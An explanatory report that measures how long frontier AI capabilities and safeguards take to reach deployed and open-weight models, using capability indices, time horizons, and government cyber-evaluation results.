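# Diffusion lags between frontier AI and the average deployed system

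## What the frontier, the installed base and a diffusion lag are

The AI systems in use today differ greatly in ability. A few laboratories hold the most capable models, while most people, companies and public bodies run something older, smaller or cheaper. New abilities reach this wider population after a delay, as do the precautions that laboratories take against misuse and failure. A *diffusion lag* is the time between when a capability or practice first appears in the most capable systems and when it reaches a stated group of other systems.

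These delays affect which AI systems a risk assessor should study. Testing the best system gives early notice of dangers that hardly anyone can cause yet. Testing the typical system covers the harm that AI could do now, but gives less warning of the harm it could do next year. Few assessors have the staff to do both thoroughly, and how they should split their effort depends largely on how long the delays are and whether precautions spread as fast as abilities.

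### The terms

The *frontier* means the most capable AI models that exist at a given date. Not all of them are publicly available. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation which tracks AI progress, partner organisations had already been using the model to find and fix bugs before its public release. The *released frontier* means the most capable models that are publicly available.

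The *installed base* is the set of all AI systems in use at a given date, whatever their age or quality. It includes a coding agent released this month and a chatbot that a parking office bought two years ago and has not updated since. The *developer* is the organisation that trains a model, and the *deployer* is the organisation that puts it to use. A hospital with a triage assistant is a deployer, while a company like OpenAI is usually both. Some systems run on an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Others run on a *closed model*, which customers can reach only through a service that its developer or a partner operates. This affects lags because the developer of a closed model can replace it for every customer at once, whereas a downloaded copy keeps running until its owner replaces it or shuts it down.

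A *capability gap* is the difference in measured ability between two groups of systems on the same date. Its unit is test points or task length, not months as for a lag. People often confuse the two, but a gap can double while the lag stays the same if the frontier starts to move twice as fast.

### An average over what?

The *average deployed system* is a typical member of the installed base, but "typical" has no meaning until someone picks the weights. Suppose a city has three AI systems in use. The first is a free chatbot that runs on GPT-5.5 Instant. The second is a coding agent on Claude Opus 4.8. The third is a tool that screens benefit claims, which several offices bought in the winter of 2024 and which runs on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from that December. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single measure of ability that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks,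 are 143.6, 157.7 and 127.4. GPT-5, for comparison, sits at 150. The scores are real and the shares in this table are invented:

| Weighting | Chatbot | Coding agent | Screening tool | Average ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 90% | 8% | 2% | 144.4 |
| Queries | 30% | 69% | 1% | 153.2 |
| Organisations | 30% | 20% | 50% | 138.3 |
| Stakes | 5% | 15% | 80% | 132.8 |

The highest and lowest averages are about 20 points apart, even though they all describe one city on one day. At its recent pace, the released frontier takes almost a year and a half to advance that far. The invented shares are plausible. An agent working through a code base can send more queries in an afternoon than a person looking for recipes sends in a year. The screening tool handles few queries, but any of them can leave someone unable to pay the rent.

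A risk assessor would most like to weight deployed systems by stakes, but nobody logs those. Most available averages weight by users or queries, which are easier to count. Any claim about "the AI that people actually use" therefore needs to include its weighting.

### What older technologies suggest

Economists have measured diffusion since 1957, when Zvi Griliches traced the spread of hybrid corn across the United States. The share of adopters usually follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly while most potential users wait to see how early adopters fare, then rises steeply, and then flattens because some people adopt very late or never. *How do new technologies diffuse?*, a chapter in the 2026 report of WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, gathers the long-run evidence, building on a historical dataset that the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn assembled. The dataset gives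 each technology's adoption lag, which is the number of years between its invention anywhere and its first recorded use in a given country. The lag averaged almost 50 years for the telegraph and about 36 for the car. It was less than 20 years for cellphones and often only a few for 3G and 4G networks. ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days because it could spread over the existing internet.

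First use is only a minimal measure of adoption, though. WIPO separates it from intensity, which covers the share of potential users who eventually adopt a technology and how much they use it. Through most of the twentieth century, technologies reached poorer countries sooner and sooner, but the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries used them generally widened. That gap has started to close for 3G, 4G and wind power. The distinction also applies to AI, since half of all firms could have adopted it while nearly all of those adopters use it only for occasional emails.

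Another weakness of the S-curve, which the WIPO chapter also notes, is that diffusion comes in successive waves as improved versions replace earlier ones. With AI, the waves are very short. In Epoch AI's data, 13 models set a new record on the ECI between September 2024 and June 2026, or one every seven or eight weeks. GPT-4 had held the record for roughly a year after March 2023, and no model since has led for as long. The share of firms using AI therefore follows an S-curve, but how far their AI lags the frontier does not, because the models they adopt keep changing.

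### From months to ability

Converting months into ability requires a scale on which ability grows. The method behind the ECI comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their problem was that any one benchmark is informative for a few years at most. Early models all fail it and later models all pass it, so models from different periods often have no useful test in common. The solution borrows from the statistics of exams. Each model *m* gets a number for ability, C, and each benchmark *b* gets a number for difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

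expected score of *m* on *b* = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The benchmarks overlap enough to link old models to new ones through the models in between.

Epoch AI now fits a more elaborate version of this and rescales the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Both anchors are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall ability predicted, and worse on one that involves images. A *capability lag*, the diffusion lag of a particular ability such as finding software vulnerabilities, can therefore be longer or shorter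 than the lag on the index.

On this scale the released frontier has moved in a nearly straight line. Epoch AI estimates that it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without that feature had improved by 6 points a year. If ability grows linearly at rate *g*, a system with lag *L* is *g* × *L* points below the frontier. At 14 points a year, a four-month lag is a gap of 4.7 points and a twelve-month lag is a gap of 14 points, compared with 6 points at the older pace.

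Analysts mostly use the formula in reverse, dividing a measured gap by *g* to get a lag. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant on 5 May 2026, Epoch AI's trend line stood at about 160.6. The model scored 143.6, which was 17 points lower, or some fourteen and a half months behind. Another reasonable method is to measure from the first model with a higher score. That was Gemini 2.5 Pro, at the end of March 2025, which makes the lag thirteen months. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Instant's score is 4.6 points wide, equal to about four months of frontier progress. Lags for single models are probably accurate only to within a few months.

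The other common scale, the *time horizon*, has a more natural unit, the time a skilled human needs for a task. A model's horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, pays professionals to attempt a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent several times on every task, fits a curve for the chance of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than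 people on the tasks they complete.

Time horizons grow exponentially. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the measure, found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months by November 2026. They estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

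A system with a lag of *L* months has the horizon that the frontier had *L* months ago. If horizons double every *d* months, the frontier's horizon has doubled *L*/*d* times since then, so the lagging system's horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(L/d).

| Lag | ECI gap at 14 points a year | Factor if horizons double every 3.6 months | Horizon when the frontier stands at 27 hours | Factor if horizons double every 7 months |
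|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.7 points | 2.2 | 12.5 hours | 1.5 |
| 7 months | 8.2 points | 3.9 | 7 hours | 2.0 |
| 12 months | 14 points | 10 | 2.7 hours | 3.3 |

The two scales agree fairly well. Epoch AI estimated that, when the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 4.3 months. Ho and colleagues fitted their own conversion before the latest speed-up and got a similar figure.

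METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This matters less for studying lags, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount cancels out of the ratio between them. A 10% error in the doubling time would change the twelve-month factor from ten to somewhere between 8 and 13. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger professionals tended to get the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

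A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. The step from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than the equally tenfold step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The table shows how much shorter the tasks are, but not how hard it would be to catch up.

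A stronger objection is that horizons measured on benchmarks may not hold in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If real work shortens every model's horizon by the same factor, the ratio between an old system and a new one stays the same. But Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations imply, which would change that ratio. If the doubling time were twice as long, the horizons of systems a year apart would differ by a factor of 3 instead of 10. Four months of data from one company cannot settle this, especially as researchers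 may give harder work to better agents, but the smaller factor may still be closer to the truth for messy office work.

Both formulas assume a constant rate of growth, which is their weakest assumption. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures, but found no sign of this on the fourth. Progress may have sped up again since. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up research at that company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its central estimate as progress at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

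When the rate of progress varies, the ECI gap equals the frontier's total progress during the lag. The gap therefore doesn't fully reflect an acceleration until the faster pace has lasted as long as the lag. If the pace doubled six months ago, the gap has already doubled for a system with a four-month lag, but has grown by half so far for a system with a twelve-month lag.

### How old the AI in use is

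The installed base has no single lag because it contains versions of every age. A simple stock model, like one for cars on the road, can illustrate how those ages are distributed. Suppose that new versions arrive steadily, that each starts with the same share of total use, and that each then loses its remaining share at a constant monthly rate δ. The amount of today's use on versions of age *a* is then proportional to e^(−δa), and the mean age is 1/δ months.

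The decay rate δ is easier to picture as a half-life, which is 0.69/δ, so the mean age is 1.44 half-lives. Based on usage records for AI models, half-lives of 12 weeks and 7 months are both plausible, depending on the group of users. A 12-week half-life gives a mean age of about 4 months, and a 7-month half-life gives about 10 months.

A version's total lag is its age plus how far behind the frontier it was at release. GPT-5.5 Instant was fourteen and a half months behind at release and turned seven months old in early December 2026, so its total lag by then was between 21 and 22 months. A service that switches to a new small model every quarter can have a very young installed base that trails the frontier by more than a year. Someone still using last spring's best model has an old system but a modest lag.

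Lags also vary widely around the mean. With a half-life of 7 months, about 9% of use runs on versions less than a month old, and roughly 31% runs on versions more than a year old, including 9% on versions older than two years. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a version two years behind the frontier has a horizon about 100 times shorter. Testing a ten-month-old model as the average would therefore not show what the newest or oldest versions in use can do.

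Averaging ability instead of age gives a noticeably different result. If *g* now denotes the exponential growth rate of the frontier's ability, a version of age *a* has e^(−ga) of that ability. A doubling time of 3.6 months makes *g* about 0.19 a month. Weighted by each age's share of use, the mean ability relative to the frontier is δ/(δ + g). This equals d/(d + h), where *h* is the half-life of use and *d* is the doubling time of ability. The mean is always higher than the relative ability of a version of average age, which is e^(−g/δ).

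| Half-life of use | Mean age | Mean ability relative to the frontier | Ability of a version of mean age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 4 months | 57% | 46% |
| 7 months | 10 months | 34% | 14% |

The reason is that newer versions are so much more capable that they pull the mean up, while very old ones can pull it down no further than zero. In the second row, with a frontier of 27 hours, the mean horizon across the installed base is a little over 9 hours, but the version of average age has a horizon of less than 4. That mean is 34% of the frontier's horizon, which corresponds to a lag of less than six months. Two analysts with the same data could therefore correctly report that the average deployed system is ten months behind or less than six, depending on whether they average the versions' ages or their horizons. The two methods agree on the ECI, where ability grows linearly and the mean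 score equals the score of a version of mean age.

If every version also trails the frontier by the same amount at release, the mean shrinks by a constant factor. With a four-month lag, the mean in the second row drops from 34% of the frontier's ability to about 16%.

The assumptions behind all this are crude, and some of them bias the answer in a known direction:

- Total use stays constant in the model. In reality it grows, and if the growth goes to new versions the stock is younger. With use doubling every year, the 7-month half-life gives a mean age of 6.4 months and not 10.
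- Every version peaks on the day of its release. Real versions need time to win users, which makes the stock a bit older.
- All use decays at one rate. This is the assumption that worries me least for chatbots and most for public bodies.

Suppose nine-tenths of use has a half-life of 12 weeks and one-tenth sits in embedded tools with a half-life of three years. The mean age is then almost 9 months, and the slow tenth accounts for more than half of it. If the high-stakes uses are in that tenth, as in the invented city, an average over queries will leave out most of what a risk assessor cares about.

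### Two lags

A *safeguard* is a measure that lowers the chance or the harm of misuse or failure. It can be part of the model, such as training to refuse certain requests; part of the service around the model, such as monitoring for misuse; or part of the deploying organisation, such as a rule that a person must check each decision. The *safeguard lag* is the time a safeguard takes to get from the frontier to a stated group of systems.

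There is no reason to expect this lag to match the capability lag. A model's abilities are in its weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets them at once. Misuse monitoring runs on the developer's service, so it doesn't come with the weights. Each organisation has to set up its own human review of decisions, with staff and a budget. The formulas above don't apply to safeguards either, because they need a steady growth rate to convert months of delay into a quantity, and safeguards have no such rate. Some deployers will never adopt a given safeguard, so their lag never ends.

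The risk of harm depends on whether an ability or the safeguard against its misuse spreads first. Suppose an ability appears at the frontier in January and reaches open-weight models seven months later, in August. A safeguard appears at the frontier in March but takes fourteen months to reach the organisations that need it, arriving in May of the following year. Harm is most likely in the nine months from August to May, when the ability is available in open-weight models but those organisations don't yet have the safeguard. Before August, few people who would misuse the ability have access to it, and after May the safeguard is in place. Harm is still possible outside that interval, because a frontier model can fail inside its own laboratory and safeguards are imperfect. If the ability spreads three months faster and nothing else changes, the dangerous interval grows from nine months to twelve.

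For deliberate misuse, averages of the two lags will tend to understate that interval, because an attacker needs only one sufficiently capable model and can choose the target with the weakest protection. The interval begins when the first usable copy becomes available, well before the average system has caught up, and ends only when the slowest organisation worth attacking has its safeguard in place.

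## How long frontier capabilities take to reach freely downloadable models

For most deliberate misuse, the danger begins when open-weight models gain a capability. Since late 2024, these models have taken four to nine months, and about seven on average, to match each new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Models that fit on a single gaming graphics card take up to a year. Some published estimates are as low as three months, mostly because analysts measure the lag from different starting dates.

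### Why abilities spread

AI developers can easily copy each other's ideas. When OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept most of the method secret, but competitors could see that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, and a paper describing its training. In Epoch AI's data, R1 scored four points above o1-preview and three below the full o1, which OpenAI had released in the meantime.

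Training a model of a given ability also takes less computation over time. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train in early 2023. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, took less than a sixth of that and scored seven points higher. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that such savings have two effects. More organisations can afford to train a model of a given ability (the access effect), and the richest laboratories can train better models than before (the performance effect). An ability can therefore become widely available while the leaders stay ahead.

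In a simple model, ability rises with the logarithm of effective compute (the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently training uses it), and every developer's effective compute grows by a factor *G* each year. A follower with a fraction *r* of the leader's computation then trails by ln(1/*r*)/ln(*G*) years. If *G* is 10, a follower with a tenth of the computation is a year behind, and one with a third is just under six months behind. These lags stay constant unless *r* changes.

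Real followers do better than efficiency gains alone would predict. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, used about one-eleventh as much training compute as GPT-5. Even if efficiency had been tripling every year, Kimi K2.5 would have had only about a seventh of GPT-5's effective compute, yet it scored less than two points lower. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but it would have to be badly wrong to fully explain why the scores were so close.

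One possible shortcut is *distillation*, in which a developer sends a stronger model a large number of prompts, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. This avoids much of the trial and error by which the stronger model learned what a good answer looks like. But distillation transfers only what the collected answers cover, so if the stronger model's service refuses to write attack code, the developer gets no examples of it. It is hard to say how many months distillation takes off the lag, because developers rarely disclose how much they use it. The developer's skill also matters. *GLM-5.3*, from the newsletter Interconnects, discusses how a model as small as GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, could match leading American ones. Its simplest explanation is that Z.ai is very good at its job.

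Finally, models of a given ability get smaller. Training a small model on far more data than usual costs its developer more but saves money for everyone who runs it. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown about threefold each year since 2022. For example, Microsoft's phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, scored five points higher on the ECI than Falcon-180B, which was 47 times as large and had come out less than eight months earlier.

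The lag used to be much longer. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, and Meta released OPT-175B, a downloadable model of the same size, 23 months later. Ben Cottier's 2022 case studies, *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models*, found that access to computing power was the main obstacle for organisations trying to replicate GPT-3. Open-weight models took 14 months to match GPT-4.

### Four months behind and eight points behind

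Epoch AI published its first ECI-based estimate of the lag in October 2025. It compared the best closed and open-weight models since January 2023 and measured how much later the open-weight models reached each score. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3, which Epoch rounded down to three in its headline. At a given time, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. The gap varied widely over the period. It closed completely for a while in the summer of 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

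The May 2026 update covers only 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the frontier was not significantly better. It tested significance by recalculating the index many times on resampled benchmark results. An open-weight model counted as having caught up with an older record-holder if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11).

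The small rise since October is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling behind, because four months is well within the earlier interval and the two methods differ. Points are also hard to compare across editions. In the October data, o3 was about 6 points below GPT-5, but the two are only 3 points apart in the Epoch AI data of September 2026.

The two figures from May also look inconsistent with each other, because a four-month lag seems far too short for an 8-point gap. At the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year, 8 points should take almost seven months. Epoch AI likens the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

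Part of the explanation is that the gap compares central scores, while the lag calculation includes a statistical allowance that favors the open-weight model. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's central score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

The other part is that the frontier rises in steps, and Epoch AI measures the lag from the end of each plateau. GPT-5 reached 150 points on 7 August 2025, and the record barely moved until Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November. Epoch AI therefore measures the lag of an open-weight model that matches GPT-5 from November, which leaves out the three months after GPT-5's launch. The record then rose quickly, reaching 158.5 points with GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, seven weeks before GPT-5.5 arrived with nearly the same score. This rise of eight or nine points took eight and a half months measured from GPT-5's launch to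 GPT-5.5's, but three and a half months from the end of one plateau to the start of the next.

Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 is a good test case. It came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.0, and the answer to "how far behind was it?" depends heavily on the definition:

| Definition | Reference point | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Since the frontier first reached roughly this score | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 8.4 |
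| Gap of 7.6 points, divided by 14 points a year | GPT-5.4 Pro, the record that day | 6.5 |
| Since the frontier first scored higher | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.0 |
| Since the frontier was first clearly higher | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 4.3 |

The 4.3 months assume that Gemini 3 Pro was not significantly better than Kimi K2.6, which their overlapping intervals suggest but do not prove.

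Someone who wants to know when today's best abilities will be downloadable needs the time from a frontier model's release until an open-weight model first scores as high, and none of these is quite that. Epoch AI's September scores allow that calculation for ten records. Kimi K3 is counted from 27 July 2026, the date by which Moonshot had promised to release its weights.

| Frontier record | ECI | Release | First open-weight match | Months |
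|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 136.6 | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
| o1 | 142.7 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | March 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 3.8 |
| o3 | 147.1 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | 147.5 | June 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | October 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 6.0 |
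| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | November 2025 | Kimi K3 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.7 |

The average lag in the table is 6.8 months. That is probably a little low, because it leaves out the records that no open-weight model had matched by mid-August 2026, starting with GPT-5.4 Pro. Individual lags are also sensitive to small errors in the scores. If o3's true score were one point lower, Kimi K2 Thinking would have matched it in November 2025, and the longest lag in the table would shrink from 9.4 months to 6.7. Three open-weight models account for seven of the ten rows, so the table provides less evidence than ten independent rows would.

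An estimate of the lag on any single day depends on when models happen to be released. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, and then drops suddenly. On 26 July 2026 the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, whose score the frontier had passed more than eight months earlier. Kimi K3's weights were due the next day, which would cut the lag to less than five months.

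### The United States and China

Epoch AI also found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. Epoch AI again took the best Chinese model on each day and found when the leading American model last scored no higher, but it used a fixed tolerance of one point instead of a significance test.

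The lag between Chinese and American models is mostly the same as the open-weight lag, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier is closed. Its seven-month average is longer than Epoch AI's other averages partly because the stricter tolerance requires a model to score closer to the frontier to count as caught up. Applying the same rule to Epoch AI's September scores puts Kimi K3 4.4 months behind at its release in July 2026, close to the shortest lag on record.

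If Chinese companies withheld the weights of their best models for longer, the open-weight lag would grow without China falling any further behind. Alibaba already offers Qwen3-Max only through its own service. Moonshot ran Kimi K3 as a service for eleven days before the date it had promised to release the weights, and it released the weights of the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in the month after that model launched.

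### On a single graphics card

The largest open-weight models need a server that few individuals own. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

More recent scores fit that. Alibaba released Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B in April 2026. Its 35 billion parameters take up about 18 gigabytes when compressed to four bits each, so they fit on top gaming cards, which have 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory. In the Epoch AI data it scored 145.0, a level the frontier had passed twelve months earlier with o3. Its uncertainty interval overlaps those of o3 and o3-pro, so a test as lenient as Epoch AI's might cut the lag to eight months. Google's Gemma 4 31B, released the same month, scored 142.4, a level the frontier had passed more than fifteen months earlier.

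These lags are slight underestimates if the scores come from uncompressed versions, because compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat. The single-card lags matter mainly to people who want no other company involved at all, since anyone willing to use someone else's hardware can rent a server for a much larger model.

### Hacking ability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in offensive cyber skills. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months. Internal tests of models released from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months.

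One of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as reverse engineering or breaking weak cryptography. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, from problems for a technically minded novice to ones that normally need a decade of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

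The other tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step without help. One, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network of about 20 machines with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier even when it was new. On this network, the best open-weight model's lag was therefore at the upper end of AISI's range, and V4-Pro's was longer.

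AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them. A model that stalls may also lack persistence on long tasks rather than hacking skill. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so their true lag could be a bit shorter. The ranges had no active defenders, which makes them easier for every model to attack than a well-protected company.

Open-weight models were also much cheaper for the same level of skill. At list prices, a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker using a model several months behind can partly compensate by making more attempts, at least on tasks where the model sometimes succeeds.

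The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government evaluator, independently reached a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's cyber abilities resembled those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and that its overall abilities resembled those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. CAISI fits a single ability score to results from many benchmarks, much as the ECI does. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a cyber lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, using a version of its index built for cyber skills. The three evaluators use different tests and definitions, so the higher number in October does not show that the lag had grown since July. All their estimates fall between four and seven months.

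### Public and private tests

These estimates assume that open-weight models are as good as their scores. Developers can tune a model to well-known public benchmarks, and Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones, plausibly for this reason. If so, the ECI understates the lag.

How far GLM-5.2 appears to trail frontier models in coding depends on the test. Z.ai placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would make it less than two months behind. But CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites command-line tools in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing real software bugs, but on PortBench they scored 42% and 78%.

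Those percentages exaggerate the contrast because scores on the public test are close to the ceiling, so odds are a fairer comparison. GPT-5.5's odds of success were 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and 5 times on the private one. But Claude Opus 4.8's odds were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both. Some of the difference must come from each model's particular strengths, and a single pair of benchmarks can't separate that from tuning.

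Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, also suggests that public benchmarks understate the lag. In the data Epoch AI used to estimate the Chinese lag, it scored 6.5 points above DeepSeek-V3.1, a gain that takes the frontier more than five months. CAISI tested both models and found only a modest improvement, particularly in cyber skills and mathematics. Forecasters should probably add a month or two to lags based on public benchmarks, although nobody has established the right correction.

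### Does a past lag predict the next one?

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI's July estimate compared open-weight models with closed models from before those jumps, so AISI warned that the estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

Within weeks, AISI and CAISI jointly evaluated Kimi K3 and found in a preliminary assessment that it was well behind the strongest American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). One test, ExploitBench, consists of 41 recent vulnerabilities in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model gets a vulnerable version of the engine and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability,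 study shows* (Shen, 2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks on which the model could run any code it liked | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The middle row is the most important, because running arbitrary code lets an attacker take over the target. Zero successes in 41 tasks are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, still far below half. Yet Kimi K3 was only 5 points behind the frontier on the ECI when it came out. A short lag in general ability evidently does not guarantee a short lag in the skill that matters to an attacker. The security company Irregular got similar results in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2, which had solved nothing in one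 of the company's suites, but Kimi K3 had no verified solutions in the harder suite.

Small differences in a model's reliability at each step greatly change how often it completes a long attack. Suppose a model has to get 32 steps right. If it succeeds at each with a probability of 98.5%, it finishes 62% of the time, but at 93% it finishes only 10% of the time. In real attacks a model can retry a failed step, but these numbers happen to resemble the actual results on "The Last Ones", which Kimi K3 completed in one attempt out of ten and the two best closed models in six and seven. Whether open models had gained the ability to break into such a network by July 2026 therefore depends on the success rate required. An attacker who can make ten attempts can use a less reliable model than one who will be caught after the first.

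*Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, an article in the technology publication The Decoder, suggests that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, may explain the shortfall. If Moonshot trained on the outputs of American models, it would have obtained few good examples of attacks, because the public versions of those models have safeguards that limit help with them. But this is conjecture, and a shortage of computing power for training on long tasks could produce the same pattern.

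The shortfall was brief. By October, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's next model, whose weights came out in November, with a closed model that Anthropic had released in June. The two performed about equally on three new ranges with stronger security than the earlier ones. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held.

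That makes a fair test of the July estimate. Adding 4 to 7 months to the April jumps gives a forecast of August to November. Kimi K3 came before that window and was too weak, and Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived right at the end of it. So the past lag roughly predicted when open-weight models would catch up, even across a jump. However, this is only one success, on a handful of networks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range, so the comparison may have missed a real difference between them.

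A lag in months is a poor guide to what open-weight models can do while they are catching up with a jump at the frontier. If the frontier goes straight from one level to a much higher one, it never has any of the scores in between, so an open-weight model a tenth of the way up the jump and one nine-tenths of the way up have trailed it for the same time, although the second is far more dangerous. During those months, results on specific tasks, such as the 41 in ExploitBench, are more informative.

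The lag is also difficult to measure because the best closed model may not be public. Every lag on the ECI compares open-weight models with the best released models, and Epoch AI notes that laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. If a laboratory uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, an open-weight model that matches it seven months after release is ten months behind the true frontier.

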